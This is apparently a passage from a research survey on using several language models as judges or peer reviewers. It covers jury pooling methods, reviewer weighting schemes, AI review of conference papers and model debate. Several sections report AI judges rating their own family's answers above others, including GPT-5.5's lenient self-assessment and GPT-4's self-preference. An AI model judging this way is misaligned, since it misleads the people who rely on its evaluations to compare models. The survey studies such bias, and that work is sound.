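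The three judges also agreed on the order, each putting GPT-5.1 first and the hospital's own diagnoses last. To correct for the judges' strictness, Bassett and colleagues used 330 human scores to convert each judge's marks into the marks a panel would typically give. This removed the average gap but reduced the difference between the best and worst scores from 29% to 13%, because the higher marks were crowded near the maximum of 5.

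In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), a jury of four models from different developers was too lenient. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and checked whether chatbots noticed the missing information or answered with unjustified confidence. Two clinicians independently judged a sample of 50 answers. The first approved 52% and the second 70%, while the four models approved between 66% and 84%. Three of the models approved more answers than either clinician, but the strictest model approved fewer than the second clinician, so part of the gap depends on which clinician sets the standard.

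Pooling verdicts did not help this jury. Kappa with the stricter clinician was 0.26 for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 0.43 for Gemini and 0.55 for Grok. Accepting an answer if at least two judges approved it gave 0.30, below the judges' average of 0.38. When most judges are too lenient, the majority vote usually is too, and counting a two-two split as approval makes it more lenient. Requiring all four to approve gave 0.56, about the same as Grok alone, and the stricter clinician still rejected 8 of the 31 answers accepted this way. The sample is too small to establish which rule is best.

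### When a mixed jury is worth its cost

The best reason to use a mixed jury is that nobody knows which judge to trust. Finding the best member requires labelled answers, and the result may not carry over to another task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was Kohli's best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but its accuracy on MNLI was only 68.3%, 3.7 points below the jury's. In the psychosis study, a developer who chose Kimi would have had a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.74 for the jury. Choosing Gemini would have improved on the jury's kappa by only 0.01.

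This argument is weaker when labelled answers from the task are available. About 100 are usually enough to tell a judge that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time, and the stronger judge alone would do better than a jury in which two weak judges can outvote it. Telling Kohli's two best MNLI judges apart, at 71.8% and 70.1%, would take several thousand labels, but choosing the wrong one would lower accuracy by less than two points.

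A mixed jury is also useful for ranking models when some of them come from the judges' own families. Afrasyab found that GPT-5.5, judging its own answers, called 14% of them overconfident. The other three judges put the figure at 30%, and all four together put it at 26%. GPT-5.5 ranked second of four models when it was the only judge, but third with the jury. The jury's order stayed the same when any one judge was removed. Favouritism explains only part of the gap, since GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of other models' answers, but a developer comparing models would want to avoid both favouritism and leniency.

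The price of a jury depends mostly on its most expensive member. At the prices Bassett and colleagues list, their three judges together cost $18.25 per million input tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 accounted for $15 of that, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for $1.25. The three judges ranked the models almost identically (a median rank correlation of 0.92), so using all three instead of one added little to the ranking. A second judge is usually the best value. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tests, going from one judge to two reduced bias more than any later addition, and judges beyond the third added little. Money saved on further judges could pay for human labels, which can reveal a bias that all the judges share.

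## Combining verdicts and choosing the members

A jury needs a rule for turning several scores into one. The table below uses the mean and the median to combine three judges' scores for four invented answers, on a 10-point scale with a pass mark of 7. Judges A and B score accurately, except that both overrate long answers. Judge C ranks the answers correctly but gives each one 3 points less than it deserves.

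| Answer | Deserved score | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8.0 | 9 |
| Brief and correct | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.0 | 7 |
| Long and wrong | 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 5.3 | 7 |
| Vague | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.0 | 5 |

C's severity lowers every mean by a point, so the brief correct answer fails. The error that A and B share also puts the long wrong answer ahead of the vague one. With the median, the brief answer passes because it no longer matters how low C's marks are. But only C noticed that the long answer is wrong, and the median discards that low mark too, so the long answer also passes.

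### Putting the judges on one scale

The simplest form of normalisation subtracts each judge's average from all its scores. Here every judge scored every answer, so this lowers all four means by the same 5.8 points and leaves their order and spacing unchanged. Subtracting the average is useful when judges score different answers, provided the batches are about equally good.

Standardising also divides each judge's scores by their spread, so that a judge who uses the whole scale doesn't count for more than one who stays near the middle. Here the division does slight harm, because it reduces the influence of C, the judge who was right. C's scores have the widest spread because A and B narrowed theirs by giving a poor answer high marks. Ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores. The average ranks are 1, 2.5, 2.8 and 3.7, with the vague answer still last.

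None of these adjustments can make the pass mark reliable, because the scores alone don't show whether C is harsh or the others are generous. Finding out requires human scores for a sample of answers. If those show that C scores 3 points too low, adding 3 points to each of its scores gives means of 9, 7, 6.3 and 5. All four answers are then on the right side of the pass mark, although the long wrong answer still ranks above the vague one.

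Sunkavalli tried a correction of this kind on the Brazilian essays, estimating each judge's severity from half of the essays and removing it from the judge's scores on the other half. The correction hardly changed which judges agreed best with the human markers. In 16 of the 66 pairs of judges, the two judges swapped places, but never by more than chance would explain.

*Agents-as-Peers* (2026) used standardised scores to check its results. It reports an average correlation of 0.61 between its 12 judges, which it treats as a sign of reliability but not of accuracy.

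### Estimating error rates without labels

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating how often each judge is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. It works with categories such as pass and fail:

1. Take the majority verdict on each answer as a provisional label.
2. Work out each judge's error rates against those labels, separately for good and bad answers.
3. Use the error rates to calculate how probable each label is, giving more weight to judges with fewer errors.
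4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels settle.

Step 3 amounts to a weighted vote, as Balasubramanian and colleagues set out. If a judge passes a share *a* of the good answers and fails a share *b* of the bad ones, then:

weight = log [ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b))]

A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality has a + b = 1 and a weight of zero. This includes a judge who rejects nearly everything, good or bad.

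To apply the method to the table, suppose that there are 25 answers of each kind and that human scores have already corrected C's severity. A and B pass 75 answers, including the 25 long wrong ones, and C passes only the 50 good ones. The majority vote therefore labels all 75 as good. Measured against those labels, A and B make no errors, and C appears to have failed a third of the good answers. With rates of 100% entered as 99% to avoid division by zero, A and B get a weight of 9.2 each, while C, the only judge that made no mistakes, gets 5.3. The calculation then puts the probability that the long wrong answers are good at 99.99%, and further rounds don't change these results.

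With the judges' true error rates, the same formula would put that probability at 4%. But the method wouldn't find the true rates even with more answers, because it assumes that judges err independently. Two independent judges who each pass half of the bad answers would sometimes pass different ones, but A and B always pass the same ones. The method therefore fits the votes better if it treats A and B as perfect and the third judge as careless than if it uses the true rates.

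Results on real verdicts are mixed. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested Dawid-Skene on six sets of yes-or-no verdicts and pairwise choices from 11 to 20 small models. Dawid-Skene was more accurate than a majority vote on three sets and less accurate on the other three. On comparisons of summaries, it was 70.5% accurate, compared with 60.0% for the majority vote. On two sets drawn from a collection of safety preferences, it was 55% accurate, compared with 70% for the majority vote.

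Finer scales also make estimation harder. *AGORA* (2026) points out that with K possible scores, the method has to estimate K(K − 1) probabilities for each judge, or 90 on a 10-point scale.

### Modelling pairs of judges

The Ising model of Balasubramanian and colleagues drops the assumption of independence. It codes each vote as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and describes the votes on good answers and on bad answers separately:

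log probability of the votes = constant + sum over judges of (h_j × vote_j) + sum over pairs of (W_jk × vote_j × vote_k)

Here h_j is judge j's tendency to pass answers with that label, and W_jk is the coupling between judges j and k. If the couplings are the same for good and bad answers, they cancel when the two labels are compared, and the best rule is again a weighted vote, with weights that account for the overlap between judges. If the couplings differ, the pattern of agreement among the judges is also evidence about the label.

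A worked example in the paper shows that knowing each judge's true error rates isn't enough to combine their verdicts correctly. Judge 1 fails an answer, and judges 2 and 3 pass it. A calculation that uses the true error rates but assumes the judges err independently gives a 97% probability that the answer is good. The real probability is 4%, because this combination of votes is 25 times as common among bad answers as among good ones, though rare among both. The example is extreme, since judges 1 and 3 pass most bad answers and fail most good ones. But Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that the problem can persist when every judge is better than chance, however many judges vote.

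In the invented jury, an Ising model could detect that A and B always vote alike and count their votes as one opinion. This would remove the false certainty about the long wrong answer, but it would leave one opinion for the answer and one against, and the votes alone couldn't show which is right.

The table gives the accuracy of three pooling methods with six real judges.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model |
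|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Summarization | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues report in a conference poster that their model gains 6 to 10 points over weighted voting with ten judges. The model needs no labels, but it needs many items, because ten judges form 45 pairs and each pair has one coupling for good answers and another for bad ones. On summarization, the smallest dataset, a simpler version with the same couplings for both labels did slightly better (80.6% against 80.1%). These comparisons leave out the best single judge, so they don't show whether the jury was worth running.

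### Separating quality from shared tastes

CARE, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, accounts for biases that many judges share, such as a preference for longer answers. It treats each score as the result of the answer's quality and a few such hidden factors. It first measures the correlation between each pair of judges' scores after controlling for all the other judges' scores. It then separates these correlations into direct links between particular judges and a few factors that affect many judges. Finally, it picks one factor to represent quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it.

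Picking the right factor is hard. CARE normally picks the one that accounts for the most shared variation, but in a jury like the invented one, where two of the three judges overrate long answers, that factor could be length. When it is doubtful that the largest factor is the right one, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers.

*VoirDire* (2026) proves that judges' scores alone can't show which shared factor is quality, and adds an experiment to find out. It changes a surface feature of an answer, tries to keep the quality the same, and checks which scores change. Padding the vague answer with extra words would raise A's and B's scores but not C's, which would identify length as a bias. It reports up to 26.8% less error on scores and up to 5.3 percentage points more accuracy on verdicts than existing methods.

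CARE's largest reported gain is a 26.8% reduction in average error on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers, but this is relative to a majority vote, which is a weak comparison. CARE's error there was only 9% lower than that of the plain mean. CARE had the lowest error on all six sets of scores, between 5% and 33% lower than that of the plain mean.

For yes-or-no verdicts and pairwise choices, Zhao and colleagues use a second version of CARE, which sorts the judges into three roughly independent groups. This version beat the plain mean on all six sets, by 1 to 13 points. The version for scores did worse than a majority vote on three of the six, so choosing the wrong version can reduce accuracy. CARE reduces shared biases but doesn't remove them. Adding a fake citation to an answer moved its CARE score by 0.233 points on a 10-point scale, and its mean score by 0.325.

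### Judges that break down

*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes four ways a judge can fail: its reply is unreadable and software turns it into zeros, it gives almost everything top marks, it mixes up two criteria, or it returns a number outside the scale. Across 13 open-weight judges, 3.4% of replies on one benchmark were unreadable. For the smallest judge, the figure reached 33% on multilingual prompts.

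If B returns 1,000 instead of 7 for the brief correct answer, the mean becomes 337, while the median stays at 7. A bigger number would move the mean further, without limit, and adding judges would reduce the shift only in proportion to their number. A program can easily prevent this by rejecting any number outside the scale. One faulty judge can then move the mean of three scores by at most 3 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

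RoPoLL replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. With one score per answer, this is the ordinary median. When judges score several criteria, each judge's full set of scores counts as one point, so an odd combination lies far from the others even if each score looks plausible by itself. The method guarantees a limit on the error as long as fewer than half of the judges are faulty and the rest are roughly right. It doesn't protect against A and B because they are two of the three judges.

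Acharya and colleagues tested the method by deliberately corrupting scores. When the corruption mixed up criteria, the geometric median had about 19% less error than the mean. When the corrupted scores were far outside the scale, it had far less error than the mean, but the ordinary median, taken separately for each criterion, did about as well. When the errors were only harmless random noise, the mean did better.

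### Whether less disagreement means more accuracy

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the judges' ratings before pooling them. Ten models compared one another's answers in pairs, and each judge's verdicts produced an Elo rating for every model. (In Elo, a rating system from chess, the winner of a match takes points from the loser.) UDA trains a small neural network to change how far each verdict moves the ratings, partly based on how closely each answer resembles the judge's own. The training pulls each judge's ratings toward the average across all ten judges, so it needs no human labels.

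On 100 new prompts that people had also judged, UDA reduced the spread between the judges' ratings by 63% and raised their average correlation with the human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. However, the plain average of the unadjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so a developer who has already run all ten judges would do better to average their ratings. UDA is more useful for improving a single judge's ratings.

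Zhang and colleagues then removed the features that compare the answers with the judge's own. The spread fell even further, by 66%, but the correlation with people dropped to 0.51, well below its starting point. Similarly, if training pulled judge C's scores toward the jury's average, C would give the long wrong answer a better mark, so it would agree more with A and B but be less accurate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reinforce a bias that most judges share.

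### How much of the gap weighting can close

Kohli tested standard pooling methods on the nine judges whose errors overlapped heavily. The last row of the table gives the estimated accuracy a majority vote would have if the same judges erred independently.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
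| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Independent judges (estimate) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the estimate for independent judges. Accuracy weighting did almost nothing, even though it used the correct labels. On MNLI the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so the four best judges together still weighed less than the other five, and the weights could do little more than break ties. A method that also accounted for correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

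Kohli concludes that the bottleneck is the correlation between judges, not the pooling method. The figures only partly support this, because giving all the weight to the best judge would close 46% of the gap on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Someone with enough labels could therefore find much better weights. Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit, but tested neither CARE nor the Ising model. The gains from those two methods don't contradict the 11% figure, since they come from other tasks and other judges and measure improvement over simple pooling.

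*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with the strongest single judge. The method uses the probability each judge gives to every possible score, so a judge that splits its probability between 5 and 9 counts differently from one that puts nearly all of it on 7. It also changes the judges' weights from answer to answer. On average, its rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.039 higher than the strongest judge's, and it beat that judge in 12 of 16 tests. The best pooling method depended on the task and the judges.

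### Replacing members

Replacing a judge can fix errors that reweighting the judges can't. Suppose judge D replaces B in the invented jury and gives the four answers 6, 8, 3 and 7. D puts two answers on the wrong side of the pass mark, while B misplaced only one, but D doesn't overrate long answers. With C's severity corrected, the medians become 9, 7, 4 and 5, which are the deserved scores.

Li and colleagues looked for such replacements among their 32 judges, using the three language-inference tasks and a set of comments that people had rated for toxicity. For each dataset, they started with the five or seven most accurate judges and tried every swap of one or two members. From the juries that were more accurate after a swap, they chose the one whose members differed from human opinion in the most varied ways.

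This measure of variety rose by between 24.8% and 56.0%, and accuracy rose by between 0.10 and 1.10 percentage points. The swaps replaced judges ranked 1st to 6th in accuracy with judges ranked 15th to 32nd. The strong judges had been giving the same verdicts as one another, so the jury lost little when one or two of them left. Swaps chosen for accuracy alone raised accuracy by between 0.70 and 2.70 points.

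The accuracy gains may be partly luck. On 1,000 items, a difference of 0.10 points is one item. Li and colleagues also used the same items to pick each winning jury from several thousand and to measure its gain. A developer who copies the procedure should choose the members on one set of labelled answers and test them on another. The gains in variety are much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

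Developers can also use labels to correct judges instead of selecting them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared using a limited set of labels to keep only the most accurate judges with using it to adjust the outputs of all of them. Keeping and adjusting all the judges usually gave better probability estimates. For example, Judge C's uncorrected scores would fail every answer in the table, but a developer who dropped it would lose the only judge that detected that the long answer was wrong.

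## Peer review among models

Without labelled answers, a developer can only guess from the votes how reliable each judge is. In peer review, the judges also answer the questions, which gives the developer more evidence. If models that write good answers also judge well, the developer could weight each model's verdicts by the quality of its answers. But nobody knows which answers are good until the models have judged them, so the method has to estimate the quality of the answers and the weights of the judges together.

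### How Peer Rank works

Li and colleagues based Peer Rank on a 2014 method for students who mark one another's work. Once every model has reviewed every pair of answers, each contestant has a win rate with each reviewer, which is the share of its comparisons that it won, with a tie counting as half a win. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Give every reviewer the same weight.
2. Score each model by its average win rate over the reviewers, using the current weights.
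3. Subtract the lowest score from every score and divide by the total, so that the results add up to 1. These are the new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle.

Take three invented models, X, Y and Z, with these win rates:

| | X's win rate | Y's win rate | Z's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X as reviewer | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Y as reviewer | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Z as reviewer | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

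In the first round all three reviewers count equally, and the scores are 0.567 for X, 0.500 for Y and 0.433 for Z. Subtracting the lowest score from each leaves 0.133, 0.067 and 0, so X gets two thirds of the weight, Y gets one third and Z gets none.

In the second round, X scores 2/3 × 0.70 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.667. Y scores 0.583, and Z drops to 0.250 because the only reviewer that rated its answers highly now has zero weight. The new weights are 56%, 44% and 0%, and after further rounds they settle at 54%, 46% and 0%. The gap between X and Z grew from 0.13 to 0.40, although no reviewer changed any verdicts.

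The model with the lowest score always loses its whole vote, even if its score is only slightly lower than the next one. The subtraction in step 3 causes this, and the paper's proof of convergence leaves that subtraction out. The proof therefore covers a less severe version of the loop than the one used in the experiments.

### What the weights added

Li and colleagues tested Peer Rank on 80 open-ended questions, using people's pairwise choices as the reference. The table gives the win rates of five models.

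| Contestant | GPT-4 as only judge | All judges, equal weights | All judges, final weights | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.856 | 0.749 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Claude | 0.709 | 0.662 | 0.685 | 0.689 |
| Vicuna | 0.340 | 0.393 | 0.376 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.342 | 0.375 | 0.346 | 0.314 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.245 | 0.320 | 0.290 | 0.286 |

As the only judge, GPT-4 ranked GPT-3.5 slightly above Vicuna, while people ranked GPT-3.5 below. Weighting the reviewers equally was enough to correct the order, but the final weights brought the win rates closer to the human ones. Their average gap was 0.015, compared with 0.040 for equal weights and 0.034 for GPT-4 alone. In a smaller test with Vicuna, Zephyr and GPT-3.5, weighting also corrected the order, but it put Vicuna only 4 Elo points above Zephyr, while the gap in the human ranking was 58.

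The gains on single comparisons were modest. The weighted reviewers matched the human majority 67.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4 alone. For the hard choice between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, where a tie was also allowed, weighting raised accuracy from 43.75% to 46.25%, or two more questions out of 80.

GPT-4 ended with 48.8% of the weight and Claude with 37.7%, so Peer Rank relied mostly on these two reviewers. Claude's large share is a weakness in the method because, as a sole reviewer, Claude agreed with people on 60.7% of comparisons, slightly less than GPT-3.5 at 62.1%. The formula in step 3 bases weight on win rate, which gave GPT-3.5 only about 5%.

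The number of verdicts Peer Rank needs also rises quickly as models are added. Each question needs 18 verdicts with three models and 7,600 with 20, unless only some of the models review.

### An entrance exam for reviewers

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *PRE*, don't assume that good writers are good reviewers. They give each candidate an exam, which consists of pairs of answers that people have already compared. A model that agrees with people on fewer than 60% of the pairs can't review. One that agrees on a share p gets this weight:

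weight = log [p / (1 − p)]

A reviewer that agrees with people 75% of the time gets a weight of 1.10, one at the 60% threshold gets 0.41, and one that guesses at random would get zero. Up to a constant factor, this is the weighted vote from the Dawid-Skene method, except that the error rates come from human labels instead of the judges' majority.

Eleven models took the exam, and those that passed then judged summaries of 100 news articles and answers to 100 open-ended questions. The table shows how often their verdicts matched human preferences. Where the judges gave scores, Chu and colleagues counted the higher-scoring text as preferred.

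| Task and format | GPT-4 alone | PRE without GPT-4 | PRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, pairwise | 73.7% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Summaries, scores from 1 to 5 | 69.6% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| Summaries, scores from 0 to 100 | 72.1% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Answers, pairwise | 78.2% | 74.0% | 78.4% |
| Answers, scores from 1 to 5 | 63.3% | 66.0% | 69.4% |
| Answers, scores from 0 to 100 | 68.0% | 70.7% | 71.1% |

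The pairwise gains over GPT-4 were under one point. Scores gained between 1.8 and 6.1 points, perhaps because a single judge often gives two texts the same score out of 5 and an average of several judges rarely does. (GPT-4 wasn't quite the best member in the last two rows. ChatGLM-Pro reached 64.9% and 68.9%, which PRE also beat.)

FastChat-T5, a model with only 3 billion parameters, qualified as a reviewer through the exam, but Peer Rank would have given it next to no weight. It stood 25th of 28 in the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, yet on pairwise comparisons of summaries it agreed with people 69.2% of the time, more than Claude-1 (67.3%, ranked 2nd) or GPT-3.5 (64.7%, ranked 5th).

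Chu and colleagues found that PRE performed almost as well when they lowered the threshold for admitting reviewers or weighted all reviewers equally. It did clearly worse when they did both, admitting every candidate and weighting them equally. They also tried an exam without labels, which only checked whether a model kept its verdict when the order of the texts changed. This exam worked better than no exam but worse than the one with human labels.

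Crowdworkers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk set the exam, so its quality depends on their judgment. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two groups of people. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' pooled ratings were reliable, so they weren't rating at random, but they seem to have been rating something different from what the experts rated. A reviewer who does well in an exam set by one group could therefore fail an exam set by the other.

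### Learning the weights without labels

*PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds on the assumption behind Peer Rank. Five randomly chosen reviewers judge each pair of answers. A model's score is the total weight of the reviewers who voted for its answers, and the program adjusts the weights until they correlate as strongly as possible with the scores. It then removes the lowest-scoring reviewer and repeats the process until 60% of the reviewers are gone.

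The test used 15 models, which form 105 pairs. The table shows how many pairs each method ordered differently from the human ranking. Random guessing would get about 52 wrong.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer (average of all 15) | 38.8 | 34.9 | 33.1 |
| All reviewers, equal votes | 24 | 22 | 22 |
| Peer Rank | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| PRE | 15 | 17 | 19 |
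| PiCO | 12 | 14.5 | 17 |

PiCO beat PRE without using any human labels, though Ning and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves. They take the result as support for the assumption that better models judge better. One of their own checks suggests that the assumption contributes less to the result than it seems to. They gave the reviewers weights that fell steadily from the best model to the worst, as ranked by humans. On Chatbot Arena, this left 23 pairs of models in the wrong order, one fewer than equal votes did. Learned weights left 18, and the full method, which also drops reviewers, left 12.

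So knowing exactly which models were better improved the result by one pair in 105, at least with weights that fall so gradually. PiCO probably gains more from removing bad reviewers. Many of the 15 models were small ones from 2023, such as Dolly-12B and StableLM-7B, and the average reviewer working alone got more than a third of the Arena pairs wrong. A pool of strong current models would have fewer bad reviewers to remove, so the gain might be much smaller.

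### When most reviewers share a taste

The example with X, Y and Z does not show whether Z deserved to lose its vote. Z may be a weak model that overrates its own answers. Or people may prefer Z's short answers, while X and Y both write long answers and favor long answers when reviewing. Either case would produce the same table of win rates and the same result. Peer Rank starts from the majority's judgment of the answers and then removes the reviewers whose answers the majority rated poorly, who tend to be the reviewers who disagreed with the majority.

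PiCO has the same weakness by design, since Ning and colleagues' stated goal is a ranking that the models have no "disputes" about. Dropping reviewers makes the weakness worse, because a dissenting model that has been removed can't be restored when the weights change.

A few human labels would resolve this. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers, and X and Y agree with them on 45 while Z agrees on 75. PRE would then exclude X and Y as reviewers and keep Z, and Z's answers would rank first. More reviews from the models wouldn't help. In a related setting, where reviewers nominate papers for acceptance, *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that nominations alone can't reveal how many papers are acceptable unless the reviewers err independently. Language models don't err independently, and Kim and colleagues found that the strong models, which Peer Rank weights most heavily, share the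 most errors.

Unequal weights also make a mixed jury less fair to its own members. Suppose each of the five reviewers in Li and colleagues' study raised its own win rate by 0.10 and lowered each of the others by 0.025. With equal weights, these biases would cancel. With the study's final weights, GPT-4 would gain about 0.036, and PaLM-2, whose weight was close to zero, would lose about 0.025. Li and colleagues tried ignoring each model's reviews of its own answers, but report that this made the results worse.

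The Language Model Council, which Justin Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a group of 20 models that wrote a test of emotional intelligence together, answered it and judged one another's answers. Each question described a conflict between people. The models had equal votes, so a model kept its full vote even if the others rated its answers poorly. In a study with human participants, the council's ranking was closer to people's judgments than that of any single judge, which is a stricter comparison than beating the average member. But because the models also chose the questions, a blind spot they share could leave some kinds of conflict out of the test as well as affect the judging.

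### Picking an answer, with the names hidden

Peer review can also select the best answer to a single question. LLM-PeerReview, a method from December 2025, has several models answer a question and score all the answers, then returns the answer with the highest combined score. One version averages the scores, and the other estimates each reviewer's reliability from the pattern of scores, much as Dawid-Skene does. Across four datasets, the two versions beat Smoothie-Global, an earlier method that also needs no labels, by 6.9 and 7.3 percentage points respectively, so the choice between them hardly mattered. The test measured the quality of the selected answers and didn't compare a ranking of the models with a human one.

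Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simple peer-review program called llm-council in November 2025. It sends the user's question to several models from different companies. The answers are labeled with letters instead of the models' names, and each model ranks them for accuracy and insight. A "chairman" model then reads the answers and rankings and writes the final reply. Karpathy made the program as a weekend project and didn't test it against human rankings. While reading books with it, he noticed that the models kept ranking GPT-5.1 first and Claude last, but he wasn't convinced and found GPT-5.1's answers too wordy.

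Replacing model names with letters prevents bias from labels, but a reviewer can still favour its own family's writing because that writing is more predictable to it. The early peer-review experiments also hid the names, and GPT-4 still rated its own answers higher than people did. In PiCO's anonymous comparisons, ChatGLM-6B and MPT-7B rated their own answers above other models' answers more often than the other models rated them that way, on all three datasets. Rewriting all the answers in one style before the review would hide more about their source than letters do, but the answers would then all have the rewriting model's style.

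Neither precaution would help if the reviewers all prefer long answers, as Karpathy's experience suggests they might. *LLM Councils Show Groupthink*, an account of an informal experiment, describes a similar problem with ideas. Its author split the models' answers into separate ideas and had two judges score them without knowing where they came from. The council kept only a minority of the good ideas, and peer review seemed to favour those that several models had suggested. This is weak evidence, because no people rated the ideas. But a council that discards ideas only one member suggested loses much of the benefit of having different members.

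### Eight families review conference papers

Scientific conferences already use AI reviewers. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) describes two cases. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, each of 22,977 papers received one AI review alongside at least two human ones, and the AI gave no score. At Agents4Science, a venue for papers written mainly by AI agents, three AI reviewers scored 253 submissions from 1 to 6. Only the 79 papers that averaged 4 or more went to human experts, who accepted 48.

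No expert read the 174 papers that the AI reviewers rejected, so the 48 acceptances don't show what share of the acceptable papers the reviewers found. That share could be anywhere from 22% (48 of 222), if all the rejected papers were good enough, to 100%, if none were. Having experts read a random sample of the rejected papers would narrow the range.

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, submitted on 3 December 2026, Wei and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,404 human-reviewed submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. They used up to eight reviewers, each from a different model family: Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi. As at a real conference, independent reviews were followed by the authors' rebuttal, a discussion among the reviewers and a decision by an area chair, who weighs the reviews.

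Individually, the models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

Even when pooled, the written comments in the eight reviews also missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. Some of these may be matters of opinion that another person wouldn't have raised either. The main measure also gives the models no credit for problems only they noticed, as Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) points out.

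After the models read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores. (Whether models should revise their answers after such an exchange is a question about debate.)

In a separate part of the study, nine models acted as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they worked from AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they worked from the original human reviews. The comparison favours the human reviews because the real area chairs had based their decisions on them, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the AI reviews led to worse decisions.

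Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including choosing more diverse models, pointing out weaknesses that earlier reviews had missed, and telling reviewers not to conform. None of them both made the reviewers independent and improved the panel's scores.

Pooling looks much better when the task is to find definite mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. An error goes on the pooled list if any one reviewer notices it, so a weak reviewer can contribute without outvoting a strong one. Each extra reviewer also adds false alarms, which Litvak didn't count. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information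 instead of inserting a mistake. Wei and colleagues found shared blind spots of this kind on a larger scale.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, also published in the autumn of 2026, reached the opposite conclusion. They found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. For one of those measures, according to Heng Li (2026) in *Is AI review better than human review?*, they had ChatGPT compare reviews by Claude Opus with reviews by people. The two models came from different companies, but if they share preferences about reviews, ChatGPT would prefer Claude's even where a human expert wouldn't. Former editors also chose between the reviews, but Heng Li objects that they hadn't read the papers closely enough to judge the scientific depth.

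Some direct evidence suggests that AI reviewers share tastes that have little to do with the research. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann et al., 2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, and found that the AI reviewers agreed with one another too much. It also found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. An author who knows that a panel of models will read the paper could do the same.

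## Debate between models from different families

Debate could make models agree more without making them more accurate, as discussion did among AI conference reviewers. When a question has a known answer, researchers can measure a debate's effect more precisely by counting how many models move towards the right answer and how many move away.

Most experiments follow the protocol of Du and colleagues, in which models revise their answers in rounds and a majority vote then decides the final answer. The revision prompts, which Ferreira and colleagues reproduce, contain the other models' full replies and ask each model to use them as additional information. The prompts don't ask models to find mistakes or defend a position, so a model that disagrees with two others gets no help in deciding which of them is wrong.

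### When revising an answer helps

Suppose that in each round, a model with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and a model with the right answer abandons it with probability b. If a share p of the answers is right before the round, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × a − p × b

The first term is the share of answers that the round corrects, and the second is the share that it spoils. They are equal when p = a / (a + b), so debate raises the models' average accuracy when p is below that threshold and lowers it when p is above. With a = 0.30 and b = 0.10, the threshold is 75%. A team that starts at 60% accuracy corrects 12% of all answers and spoils 6%, so it gains 6 points. A team that starts at 85% corrects 4.5% and spoils 8.5%, so it loses 4 points, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil.

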